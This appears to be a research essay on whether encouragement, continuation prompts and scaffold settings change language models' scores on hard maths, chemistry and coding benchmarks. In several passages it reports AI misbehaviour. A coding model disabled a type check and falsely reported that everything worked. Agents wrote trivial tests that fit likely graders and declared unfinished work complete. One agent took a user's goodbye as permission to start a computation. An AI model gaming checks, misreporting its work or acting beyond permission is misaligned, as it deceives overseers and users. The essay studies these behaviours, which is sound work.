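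A long context may shorten a model's reasoning even when it contains nothing misleading. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare before problems from IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics questions with short answers. The average reasoning length of the open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 24,180 tokens to 11,876, and its score fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs gave almost the same result.

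They then added "Wait, let's check everything again." to reasoning that two models had produced after the Shakespeare text. With the text still in the context, Gemma 4 31B's score rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. With the text removed, it rose to 71.8%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the gains were 0.7 and 1.5 points. The message and the earlier reasoning were the same in both cases, so for Gemma the amount of irrelevant text mattered more than whether it received the message. In a real continuation, the earlier text is the model's own work and some of it is useful. Even so, a message that works in a short conversation may not produce the same gain after several hundred thousand tokens.

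### What carries over from poems to hard problems

An agent in the poetry task receives a score after every batch, so it can improve gradually. A model working on a FrontierMath problem usually gets no such feedback. Its answer is either right or wrong, and it may have no way to check which. Telling a model that 9 out of 10 is achievable helps only if it can tell that its current score is lower, such as 4.

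Telling a model that it can succeed is most informative on open problems, but the model may already be too optimistic about those. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a frontier model estimate its chance of settling each of 100 open conjectures before trying. The estimates were much too high, although the model succeeded more often on the conjectures it rated more promising. Such a model does not seem to need convincing that success is possible. It could still give up after its first approach fails, which the initial estimates do not measure.

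The distinction between propensity and efficiency carries over more easily. Two models might score the same because one reasons well but stops early and the other reasons less efficiently but uses its whole budget. A continuation prompt would then help the first more. On the poetry task, Fulcrum Research found that Claude Fable 5 beat every other model with smaller label budgets, but did not improve at the largest budget and ended at about the level of Opus 4.6. A test at a single budget would have missed either its lead or its plateau.

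### Demanding more effort before the model starts

The closest test of effort on a hard reasoning benchmark also comes from Rodionov and colleagues. They tried several prompts that asked for more thorough reasoning and reported the best one, which the Chinese company DeepSeek uses for its V4 model. It demands "Absolute maximum" effort, forbids shortcuts, and tells the model to check every assumption and write out each alternative it rejects. On IMOAnswerBench, it had almost no effect:

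| Model | Standard prompt | Maximum-effort prompt | Change in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 74.4% | −0.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 73.8% | +15% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 73.9% | +14% |

Gemma's gain is about four problems out of 400, and choosing the best of several prompts makes finding some gain more likely. With the Shakespeare text in front, the effort prompt raised two models' scores by 2.7 and 3.9 points and lowered the third's by 2.2. These models reason at length by default, so asking them to be thorough may change little.

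Specific instructions may work better than a general demand. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) tested a small reasoning model with instructions to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, identify the relevant framework and notice when information was missing. These instructions improved its accuracy on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, but the 0.7-point gain on GPQA was within chance. Another prompt, which sounded equally careful but encouraged the model to express uncertainty, lowered its accuracy on all three tests.

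*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of simple instructions, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. The model learned from another model's explanations in stage 1, from its own correct solutions in stage 2, and from pairs of its own correct and incorrect solutions in stage 3. The researchers tested it on 5,000 reactions and counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the recorded product.

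They added one of three instructions to the original prompt: commit to the first well-supported answer, consider at least two possible products, or work carefully and at length. The model answered each reaction question eight times under each instruction. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets.

| Instruction | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
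|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 29.0% (488) | 38.8% (469) | 41.3% (475) |
| Commit | −1.03 (451) | −0.82 (432) | −0.49 (437) |
| Consider alternatives | +0.14 (516) | −0.69 (496) | −0.46 (505) |
| Think more | −0.90 (651) | −0.26 (608) | −0.42 (612) |

No instruction produced a reliable gain at any stage. The only gain could easily be due to chance, and four of the losses remain statistically significant after correcting for the nine comparisons. "Think more" made the reasoning about 30% longer but did not improve the answers.

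Formatting explains part of the result at stage 1. Among answers that the scoring program could read, "think more" was 1.15 points more accurate than no instruction. This subset might contain easier reactions, so the figure is not clear evidence of a benefit, but it does show that the 0.90-point loss was not simply due to worse chemistry.

The model's training may also have left it unable to use the extra reasoning. Before training, it used phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" in every solution. The explanations it learned from rarely contained them, and after training, only 13% of its own solutions did. Asking it to consider alternatives more than doubled the frequency of such phrases at stage 1 but produced no reliable gain in accuracy. The researchers did not repeat these tests on their larger model.

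The model received all these instructions before it began reasoning. They can show whether demanding effort changes a first attempt, but not whether it has an effect in a continuation prompt, which comes after the model has reached an answer and stopped.

### Different messages after the same answer

Aneesh and colleagues also tested messages sent after the first answer. They sent the same message whether the answer was right or wrong, so it contained no reliable information about correctness. Each model had one further submission. At stage 3, its first answers were right 41.6% of the time, and it responded as follows:

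| Second message | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Final accuracy compared with neutral review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: review, then keep or change the answer | 3.6% | 1.8% | (41.1%) |
| There may be an issue | 11.7% | 3.9% | −2.1 points |
| The answer is incorrect | 32.3% | 6.4% | −9.2 points |
| An evaluator marked it incorrect | 30.1% | 5.8% | −8.7 points |
| The answer is correct; verify it | 2.6% | 1.7% | +0.4 points |

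Wording mattered even with the same number of submissions. Negative messages led the model to correct more wrong answers, but also to abandon many more right ones. The positive message did slightly better than the neutral one because the model kept more of its right answers, while the rate at which it corrected wrong ones hardly changed. This kind of reassurance encourages a model to keep its first answer, even when that answer is wrong and a tester wants it to change.

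When the model solved the reaction again from scratch, its repair rate was 17.4%, nearly three times the rate after it was told that its answer was incorrect. The fresh attempts also lost fewer right answers (25.1% against 32.3%). So although the model was told to give a new answer, its earlier answer seems to have made a correct one harder to find.

The chat format removed the model's earlier reasoning before the second message, leaving only its final answer. If the earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation, the model might respond differently, for example by finding the step where it went wrong. A tester comparing messages therefore also has to either keep the reasoning in every conversation or remove it from all of them.

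### Getting a model to attempt the task

Wording could have a larger effect on a model that has barely tried. In August 2026, researchers tested this with Qwen-3-Coder-30B, an open model that does not write out long reasoning before it acts. They asked it to install an automatic check on a small Python program and then save its changes. The check, mypy, looks for errors in how code uses data types. The program already contained such errors, and the researchers told the model to fix any that appeared.

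As the number of errors grew, the model more often gave up without making any edits. With 10 errors, 58 of 100 runs ended without saved changes, but the model had made edits in all but one of those. With 258 errors, 76 runs ended without saved changes, and the model had made no edits in 71 of them. Those runs typically stopped after 17 of the 100 allowed steps. In one, the model installed the check, saw it block the changes and reported that everything was working as intended.

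The researchers then added a note about grading to the version with 258 errors:

| Note in the prompt | Runs in which the model began a verified repair |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 100 |
| Full credit only for a complete solution | 1 of 100 |
| Credit in proportion to the errors fixed | 41 of 100 |

The partial-credit note clearly got the model to try, but the model never finished the task honestly, so the large increase in effort would not have changed an all-or-nothing score. The step limit partly explains the failure to finish, since 18 of the partial-credit runs reached it during a repair. With each grading note, the model used a workaround, such as disabling the check, in 12 of 100 runs.

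Even the amount of progress is hard to judge from the error count. In the most successful example, the count fell from 258 to 1, but the one error left was an indentation mistake the model had introduced. Mypy normally stops checking at an error like that, so many of the original errors may have remained.

The note described a reward, so the result is not evidence that praise or urging would have worked. The note is closer to the scoring rule in the FrontierMath prompt, and a tester could not truthfully add it to a benchmark that gives no partial credit. For hard mathematics, the result suggests asking for partial results when they are useful, but not expecting more complete solutions.

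A warmer tone does not necessarily keep a model from giving up. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared six messages to a small model, with 50 episodes for each. The model abandoned 4 to 6 episodes after each of the four messages in technical language, and 18 and 7 after the two in "relational" language. Those two results differ so much that tone alone probably doesn't explain them.

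### Earlier work on emotional prompts

Researchers have been interested in encouraging language models since at least 2023. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes early work that improved performance by adding phrases such as "This is very important to my career" and "Are you sure?" to prompts.

Later tests found less consistent effects. Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, tried 60 combinations of opening messages, including "This will be fun!" and "You are highly intelligent." On 100 school mathematics questions with step-by-step reasoning, one model scored an average of 5.3 points higher with a message than without one, another scored 3.2 points higher and a third scored 1.6 points lower. They concluded that "the only real trend may be no trend." An automatic search usually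 found better prompts than the ones they had written, including one that presented the questions as a Star Trek mission.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, ran a larger test with harder questions. They gave five models eight variations on a prompt, including threats, offers of money and the sentence about the user's career. Few variations significantly changed overall scores on GPQA Diamond or MMLU-Pro. One exception was a story about a mother's cancer treatment, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's MMLU-Pro score by almost 10 points but did not have this effect on the other models.

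They also report swings of up to 36 points on individual questions, but these are weaker evidence. If a model gets a question right half the time, its scores on two identical prompts, with 25 trials each, will differ by 28 points or more about once in 20 comparisons. Thousands of comparisons would produce many such swings by chance.

Emotional language can also lower accuracy. In *TEMPER* (2026), rewriting mathematics problems in an emotional style, without changing the mathematics, lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points depending on the model and test. *Emotion Prompts Don’t Help. Reasoning Does*, an informal test of multiplication on 40 models, found that praise at the start of the prompt made 13 answers better and 22 worse, a difference that could be due to chance.

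A phrase may help for reasons other than its ordinary meaning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) edited a language model's training data so that the phrase "Think duck duck goose" would work like a reasoning instruction. Accuracy on MATH-500 with that phrase rose from 6% to 17%, compared with 15% for "Think step by step" after the same edit. An encouraging sentence could similarly work because it resembles text that came before good solutions in training, in which case another sentence with much the same meaning might have no effect.

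### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these experiments compares encouragement with a neutral message after the same unfinished or incorrect solution to a hard problem, at equal computation. A tester could do so by making four copies of each saved trajectory, rather than two as in the earlier design, and sending each copy a different message:

| Message | Text |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Continue working on this problem, then submit a final answer. |
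| Encouraging | The same text, followed by "Don't give up. Give this your best effort." |
| Informative | The same text, followed by "This problem has a known solution." |
| Irrelevant | The same text, followed by "The library opens at nine on weekdays." |

The irrelevant sentence checks whether adding any words changes the answer. The informative sentence must be true and must give the model information it doesn't already have, so the problems should come from a set that the model has been told includes some with no solution. The tester should fix several wordings of each message before seeing any results, so that the outcome doesn't depend on one lucky phrase.

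As before, each copy gets the same number of submissions (here, one more) and no correctness feedback. The system prompt should say that every first answer will receive an automatic follow-up, so that the model does not take the message as a sign of a mistake. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of how persistent agents treat rules, uses a similar safeguard. Its scaffold sends every model the same messages up to six times, each labeled as not coming from the user. Without the label, an agent might think the user was insisting on the task or granting permission for something.

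On an open model, the tester can compare the messages at equal tokens by pausing every copy at the same points, such as 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, and requiring an answer. On a closed model, the nearest equivalent is to run separate copies with different token limits and record how many tokens each used. The tester should also let some copies stop on their own.

The number of problems matters too. Suppose the neutral and encouraging copies differ in correctness on 10% of problems, and the true difference in their last-answer scores is three points. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of problems needed is approximately:

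n ≈ (1.96 × √0.10 + 0.84 × √(0.10 − 0.03²))² / 0.03² ≈ 870

The 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond would be enough, while the 41 unpublished problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier would not.

If copies given encouraging messages score higher only when they can choose when to stop, and not at equal token counts, then encouragement works by making the model compute more, and a larger budget with a neutral message might do the same. If they still score higher at equal token counts, the words improve the reasoning itself. The copies given informative messages would show whether a mathematician's "this can be solved" helps because it is encouraging or because it tells the model something it did not know.

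## Reports from mathematicians and users of coding agents

The belief that encouragement helps comes mostly from people who were trying to solve a problem rather than measure an effect. Mathematicians report better results after urging a model on. Programmers report that agents stop before finishing a job and get further when told to continue. Many of these tasks were harder and longer than those in the controlled tests of wording, but the users rarely reran a task without the message.

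### "You can do this"

The best-known report concerns AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical objects, such as the smallest set of points with some property. A language model writes a program to look for the object, a scoring program grades what it finds, and the language model modifies the programs that scored best. In 2025 four mathematicians, including Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, tried it on 67 problems. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Gómez-Serrano says positive reinforcement such as "You can do this" seemed to help, and adds, "We don't know why."

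The team published several comparisons, but none between searches with and without encouragement. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares different numbers of parallel searches, and an expensive language model with a cheap one. *Finding interesting mathematical objects with ML* (Wagner, 2025) describes a test of expert advice in which three colleagues spent 2, 5 and 30 minutes on an arbitrary graph problem and wrote down suggestions. Each search kept the character of the advice it started from and improved on it.

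The team came closest to testing encouragement in an experiment on Nikodym sets. In a finite plane, a Nikodym set is a set of points such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. For planes of q² points, where q is a square, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only about q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues repeated the experiment after telling it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible. It immediately found sets within a constant factor of that number, and eventually matched it. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is about a million omitted points instead of 94,000.

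The added sentence gave AlphaEvolve a target, and the scoring program showed how far short each attempt fell. The sentence therefore worked under the same conditions as the poetry-task message that high scores were possible, and it provides little evidence about the effect of praise.

If praise does help AlphaEvolve, it would have to change the programs the model writes, perhaps by leading it to try bolder modifications. Praise probably doesn't help by preventing the model from giving up, because the system keeps calling the model whatever it last wrote. Outsiders could test this. Google DeepMind's *Mathematical Problem Repository for AlphaEvolve* (2025) includes the prompts, scoring code and starting programs for many of the problems. It does not include the code that runs AlphaEvolve, but there are open-source systems of the same kind. On one problem, a cheap model beat the best published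 result for a few dollars, so dozens of runs with and without the phrase would be affordable.

### A prompt that forbids giving up

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 1970s problem about networks. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* attributed the success to telling the model not to give up. It also reported that many mathematicians have seen models try to avoid a hard problem by pointing to earlier failed attempts.

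The full prompt, in OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*, tells the model to assume that a proof exists, not to answer that the problem is open, and to work for at least eight hours before it considers stopping. It contains no praise, and much of it concerns how to organise the search. The model could run up to 64 agents at once. It had to withhold the favoured approach from most of them, abandon any approach that stalled unless someone found a new idea for it, and assign other agents to check every candidate proof for errors.

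Any of these instructions could have made the difference. The assumption that a proof exists, for example, both encourages the agents and steers them away from looking for a counterexample. Finding out which instructions mattered would take repeated runs with individual ones removed, but OpenAI's document contains only the prompt that worked.

### Do models underestimate what they can solve?

To explain such reports, Goedecke (2026) argues in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* that models give up on problems within their reach because they became able to solve long-standing problems before they learned that they could. He recommends reminding the model of the hard goal, refusing easier substitutes and reassuring it about its abilities.

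His main example is an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how secure the full cipher is. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reproduces the messages its researcher sent to Claude Mythos Preview. At first the model did not engage with the problem, and its early runs ended by stating that there was "nothing easy to find". The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try.

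Claude then rewrote its own scaffold to tell its agents to look for new ideas, and found some that helped against six rounds. When the researcher asked for an attack on seven rounds, Claude worked for days with only three more substantive messages. In them, the researcher asked for new attacks instead of simple ones, then refused a switch to a different cipher, and finally said that the aim was not "low hanging fruit". Three days after the last message, Claude found the key idea. The finished attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, and reaching it took a billion tokens of output and about $100,000 of computing.

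This is good evidence that the model could do more than its first refusal suggested, but weaker evidence that encouragement helped. Anthropic calls the last message "words of encouragement", but all three messages mainly restate the task, and the reply to the original refusal led to a new scaffold. Anthropic doesn't report a run with the new scaffold and the same budget but without the later messages.

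The same report also describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second agent working on the same idea found a way to use it. The researcher mostly helped with project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas, so in this case a second attempt seems to have mattered more than encouragement.

Goedecke also cites the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With ten disks, the shortest solution takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves, and DeepSeek-R1 declined to write them out on the grounds that doing so was impossible. But Goedecke concedes that such a refusal may reflect a real limit on output length. When he tested a small model altered to remove its refusals, it attempted the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, but failed about halfway through.

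A general lack of confidence can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model that estimated its chances on open conjectures before trying them was far too optimistic.

Goedecke expects the problem to shrink as models learn about AI discoveries from training data and the web. A tester could check this now by giving some copies of a model an accurate account of such discoveries before a hard problem, and other copies an unrelated text of the same length.

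### Agents that declare the work finished

Coding agents also stop early on work that is plainly within their ability. One researcher who often gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long tasks found that they skipped large parts, gave poor reasons for stopping and ignored instructions to continue until a condition was met. Sometimes the agent checked the condition, found it was not met and stopped anyway. These problems were most common on large tasks that the researcher had not broken into pieces, and often came after a stretch with little progress. The agents could get further if told to continue.

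In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes a similar pattern from training and evaluating coding agents. An agent would reason about which tests the evaluation was likely to run, write a couple of easy tests of its own, and stop once they passed, without meeting the real requirement. Fu gives an example from a DeepMind paper in which a model tests only whether its function returns an empty list when given one. A function that always returns an empty list would pass that test.

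Another user saw an agent continue too long. When the user said goodbye to end a chat with the agent, which was based on Opus 4.6, it took this as permission to start the computation it had just proposed. Whether a model stops too early or continues too long may therefore depend on the task and scaffold.

The researcher and Fu suggest several causes. All of them are hypotheses, and different evidence would support each one:

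| Hypothesis | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Training penalised long or costly runs | Copies trained without the penalty stop later on the same tasks |
| The model learned to finish before its context window filled | Early stops come later when the window is larger |
| Training against endless loops also discouraged persistence | Copies without that training continue for longer after progress stalls |
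| One agent's notes call the project complete, and later agents accept this | Deleting the statement and restarting from the same files leads to more useful work |
| Agents decide unreliably, and a single wrong decision ends the run | Repeating the decision from the same saved point usually leads the agent to continue |
| The model does only what it expects a grader to check | Describing a stricter grader makes the model work for longer |

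Only someone who controls a model's training can directly test the explanations involving length penalties and endless loops. Users can investigate the others, and some evidence already exists on two of them. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its context window filled, which fits the idea that it learned to avoid running out of space. But Opus 4.6, which has a million-token window, often stopped long before reaching the limit, so that idea cannot be the whole explanation.

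An agent could often stop early even if each decision about whether to stop were usually right. If it wrongly stopped 2% of the time at each of 50 points, it would end early in about 64% of runs (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The researcher doubts that this explains most cases, because a merely unreliable agent should sometimes be far too thorough, and the researcher had not seen that.

Fu favours the explanation that agents guess how they will be graded. Fu cites an OpenAI study in which a model's written references to being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests during training, but stayed at zero on capability tests. Coding tasks are more like capability tests, so the agents' reasoning about likely tests is better evidence for Fu's view than this study. Fu adds that forcing the agent to loop, or giving it better training examples, reduces the problem considerably, but that the underlying cause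 is still unclear.

### Loops that send the task back

Programmers started using loops of this kind in 2025. In July the programmer Geoffrey Huntley shared a short script that reruns a coding agent whenever it finishes. People named the technique Ralph Wiggum, after a character in *The Simpsons*. DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* describes the usual version, which checks the agent's work with something objective, such as a test suite, and repeats until the work passes.

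Huntley's loop starts the agent fresh each time, with its earlier work saved in files, so it resembles the handoff to a new agent in the poetry experiments more than a continuation prompt. Dev Interrupted's *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop* (2026) presents the fresh start partly as a way to avoid compaction.

By late 2025 Anthropic had turned the technique into an official plugin for its coding agent, Claude Code. The programmer d4hines (2026) objected to the plugin's coercive language and proposed changing it. d4hines also ran loops in which a fresh context judged the work, and thought this helped a bit, but had no benchmarks to confirm it.

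A built-in command called /goal followed in May 2026, according to Inventive HQ. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that Claude normally judges when a task is complete. With /goal, the user states a condition, and a second, smaller model checks after each turn whether it has been met. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* says that if it has not, Claude starts another turn instead of returning control to the user. The second model also gives a short reason, which Claude uses as guidance. The loop ends if the second model judges that the goal is met or impossible.

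With /goal, a second model judges whether Claude has finished. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes the Claude Code team's explanation that Claude then no longer has to decide what is "good enough". The second model's reasons can also show Claude what is still missing, so /goal adds feedback as well as time. If a user finds that /goal works better than typing "Continue", the feedback may explain why.

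One programmer ran Claude in a loop, telling it to form hypotheses, run experiments and continue until it reached a target score. The programmer also said that the target was achievable and that they believed in Claude. Five hours later, Claude had done very well. The advice, the measurable target, the reassurance and the five hours of work could each have contributed.

### Why success stories are hard to interpret

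A single well-documented case can prove that a model stopped too soon, if the model said nothing remained to be found and later found something valuable. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, or whether the message, the extra computation or a lucky new attempt made the difference. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models also found more correct answers after a neutral message with no encouragement.

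People who prompt a model by hand often help it as well as asking it to continue. The mathematician Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to prove a 1983 conjecture about an optimisation method. He told Quanta Magazine that the model kept producing incorrect proofs, and that he checked each one, kept the correct parts and sent them back with a new prompt. When OpenAI's models attempted ten research questions in the First Proof challenge in February 2026, OpenAI staff sometimes suggested strategies for them to retry.

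Successes are also more likely to be published than failures. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI's scattered successes in mathematics sit in "a big sea of unreported failures". When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems at under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. The success rate would be 50% if OpenAI had tried 20 problems, but 1% if it had tried 1,000. Georgiev and colleagues avoided this bias by reporting all 67 problems they tried. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight.

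Selective reporting can make a useless phrase look effective. Suppose 1,000 people write "You can do this" after a failed attempt, and the next attempt succeeds 5% of the time whatever they write. Fifty people will see a success. If 40 of them post about it, and only 40 of the other 950 post about their failures, half of the published accounts will describe a success after encouragement.

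## What published scores disclose, and what changing a setting did to them

Published benchmark scores mostly avoid the selection problem of user reports, because testers normally run every question and count the failures. But readers can't learn anything about continuation from a score unless they know what the scaffold did when the model stopped, which testers often don't report. In a few cases, testers ran the same model on the same test under two documented settings, and some scores tripled while others stayed the same.

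### What 61 sources left out

McFadyen and colleagues looked up how other testers had run the seven benchmarks in their study. They went through 61 sources (benchmark papers, leaderboards, and the announcements and technical reports that developers publish with new models) and noted which settings each one gave:

| Setting | Sources that did not give it |
|---|---|
| Limit on turns | 57 (93%) |
| Limit on cost | 57 (93%) |
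| Limit on time | 47 (77%) |
| Token budget | 42 (69%) |
| Independent runs per task | 34 (56%) |
| Submissions allowed per run | 28 (46%) |

In one place they give the total as 60, which would change these percentages by less than two points.

Suppose a developer reports a score of 40% on a mathematics test without giving any settings. The scaffold may have accepted one answer and ended the run, asked the model to reconsider and counted either answer, or told the model to continue each time it stopped without answering. Knowing that the model had only one submission would rule out the second possibility. A turn limit would cap the number of times the scaffold could have prompted the model, and a token budget would show how long the model could have continued. But none of the six settings covers the messages sent to the model, so a source could report all six without revealing whether the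 scaffold asked the model to continue.

Sources omit different settings for different benchmarks. All nine sources for Humanity's Last Exam allowed one submission, but only two gave a token limit, which was 8,192 tokens of output in the exam's original paper and 96,000 tokens of thinking in Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking. For SWE-Bench Pro, 16 of the 20 sources didn't give the number of submissions. The two that gave a turn limit allowed between 50 and 250 turns. From their own runs, McFadyen and colleagues estimate that those limits correspond to about 473,000 and 16 million tokens, so two testers who don't report the limit could differ more than thirtyfold in the computation they allow.

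The number of runs also affects the score. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. The model solved 29% of them in an average run, 35% in at least one of two runs, and 46% in at least one of 32. The gains shrank with each doubling of the number of runs. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten problems the model had never solved, and the model solved none. The 46% figure includes problems that GPT-5 solves only occasionally, so using it as the headline score would overstate by 17 points what a user gets from one run on average.

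Many of the scores published without a setting probably come from the usual procedure of one run and one answer. But readers have to assume this, and the assumption matters most when they compare two developers' announcements.

### A continuation prompt that comes with the software

Many testers build their scaffolds on existing software. One widely used package is Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute publishes as open source. McFadyen and colleagues ran their experiment on it, and Epoch AI uses it for FrontierMath.

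UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes a standard agent included in Inspect, which passes messages between the model and its tools until the model calls a submit tool. If the model replies without calling any tool, the software sends it a message that begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement" and then asks it to submit its final answer if it believes it has finished.

The software's default settings send a continuation prompt, so a tester who leaves them alone will use one without having decided to. UK AISI's stated reason for the prompt is that models sometimes write that they are about to submit an answer and then don't. But the software sends the same message to a model that has written that it can't solve the problem, and that model then has to keep working or submit something. If the test gives no credit for a blank, the message can raise the model's score but can't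 lower it.

A model that submits a guess isn't prompted to continue, because the agent accepts only one submission by default. If two models are equally stuck, but one tends to write that it can't solve the problem and the other tends to submit a guess, the default settings prompt only the first to keep working.

A tester can change nearly all of this. The message can be any text, or a small program can decide after each turn whether to send something, continue silently or end the run. If the tester allows three attempts, the agent marks each submission and lets the model try again after a wrong one, which tells the model that its answer was wrong. If the tester removes the submit tool, the run ends by default the first time the model stops calling tools. A full context window also ends the run unless the tester turns on compaction or truncation (dropping old messages). Another option repeats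 a request after the model refuses it.

A reader would therefore need the version of the software and the list of changed options. Epoch AI provides part of this for FrontierMath by giving the benchmark a new version number whenever it upgrades Inspect. Its published prompt explains the token limits and the forced submission in detail, but not what happens if a model stops without calling a tool. To find that out, a reader has to check the code, which Epoch AI also publishes.

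### FrontierMath's limit grew a hundredfold

FrontierMath is better documented than most benchmarks, and its history shows how a changing token limit affects comparisons over time. McFadyen and colleagues list a limit of 10,000 tokens per conversation for the 2024 paper that introduced the benchmark, although elsewhere they write that the paper set no fixed limit. Epoch AI's tests in the spring of 2025 allowed 100,000 tokens. In July, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reported that more models were reaching that limit and that Epoch AI planned to rerun several of them with a higher one. The limit rose to 1 million in November.

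Epoch AI had already tried the larger budget on GPT-5. With 100,000 tokens, the model scored 25% and went over the limit on 3% of the problems, or about nine. With 1,000,000 tokens, it never reached the limit and scored 29%. Solving all nine of those problems would have added only about three points, so something else probably contributed to the four-point gain. Chance may have contributed, since Grok 4 scored 14% and 12% in two runs of the same test, a difference that Epoch AI treats as noise. The prompt may also have had an effect, because it states the token limit.

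Those runs used GPT-5's medium effort setting because a software bug had prevented Epoch AI from using high effort, as it had intended. GPT-5 had scored 27% at high effort under the old limit. Anyone who compared that score with the 29% without checking the limits would conclude that GPT-5 does better at medium effort than at high effort.

When the token limit rose, Epoch AI reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. The other scores still came from the old limit, so a chart of the first version of FrontierMath can mix scores from both limits. This makes little difference for a model that rarely used 100,000 tokens. But the old limit could lower scores most for the models that reasoned longest, so some of the apparent progress between a model tested in the summer of 2025 and one tested that winter may come from the higher limit.

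In the second version of the benchmark, from June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 but kept the limit of 1 million tokens. An earlier change, in November 2025, had altered the limit and left the problems almost the same. Scores from early 2025 and late 2026 therefore differ in both the token limit and the problems used, and nobody can separate the effects of these changes from the progress of the models without running the old models again.

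Two testers can also get different scores for the same model at the same date. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares two scores for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. OpenAI reported over 32% with a Python tool, while Epoch AI's scaffold got 11%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, more computation or a different set of problems (OpenAI had 180 problems and Epoch AI had 290). OpenAI disclosed that it counted only first attempts, so repeated attempts can't explain the gap, but the three explanations Epoch AI suggested remain possible.

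Equal scores can also come from solving different problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in OpenAI's web app, where it could search the web, and six in Epoch AI's usual scaffold, but only four were the same. The change of setting may not have caused the difference, because GPT-5 also solves partly different problems from run to run with the same settings. Still, a tester looking for the effect of a setting needs the results for each problem as well as the totals.

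Detailed records let readers estimate how much a known fault could have changed a score. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro, 10 of the 290 problems still failed for technical reasons after at least ten retries, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. If Gemini had solved all ten, its score of 38% would have been about three points higher. That difference is nearly as large as the one the tenfold budget made for GPT-5.

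### Letting a model keep its earlier reasoning

Memory settings have the largest documented effects on scores. They determine how much of its earlier work a model can use when it continues, although they do not themselves prompt it to continue.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of puzzle games that the model plays without instructions, so it has to work out the rules as it plays. Scores depend on how many actions the model needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official scaffold.

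After every action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning. It kept the model's past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or guesses behind them, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model lost the record of its early moves.

OpenAI changed both, keeping the reasoning from one action to the next and replacing the deletion of old messages with compaction. On the public set of games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens, mainly because it no longer had to repeat its thinking. It received no messages encouraging it to continue, and it couldn't see its score while playing.

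OpenAI had an interest in the result, since it was testing its own model and recommending its own software. It also reports only the combined effect on the score, so the contribution of each setting is unknown. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5's score is an official one, and the public games seem easier, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% officially, both with the official scaffold. If the new settings also tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's official score, it would reach about 23%, still below Opus 5. Opus 5 might also have scored higher with more effort, since according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was time to test it only at its high setting, not its maximum.

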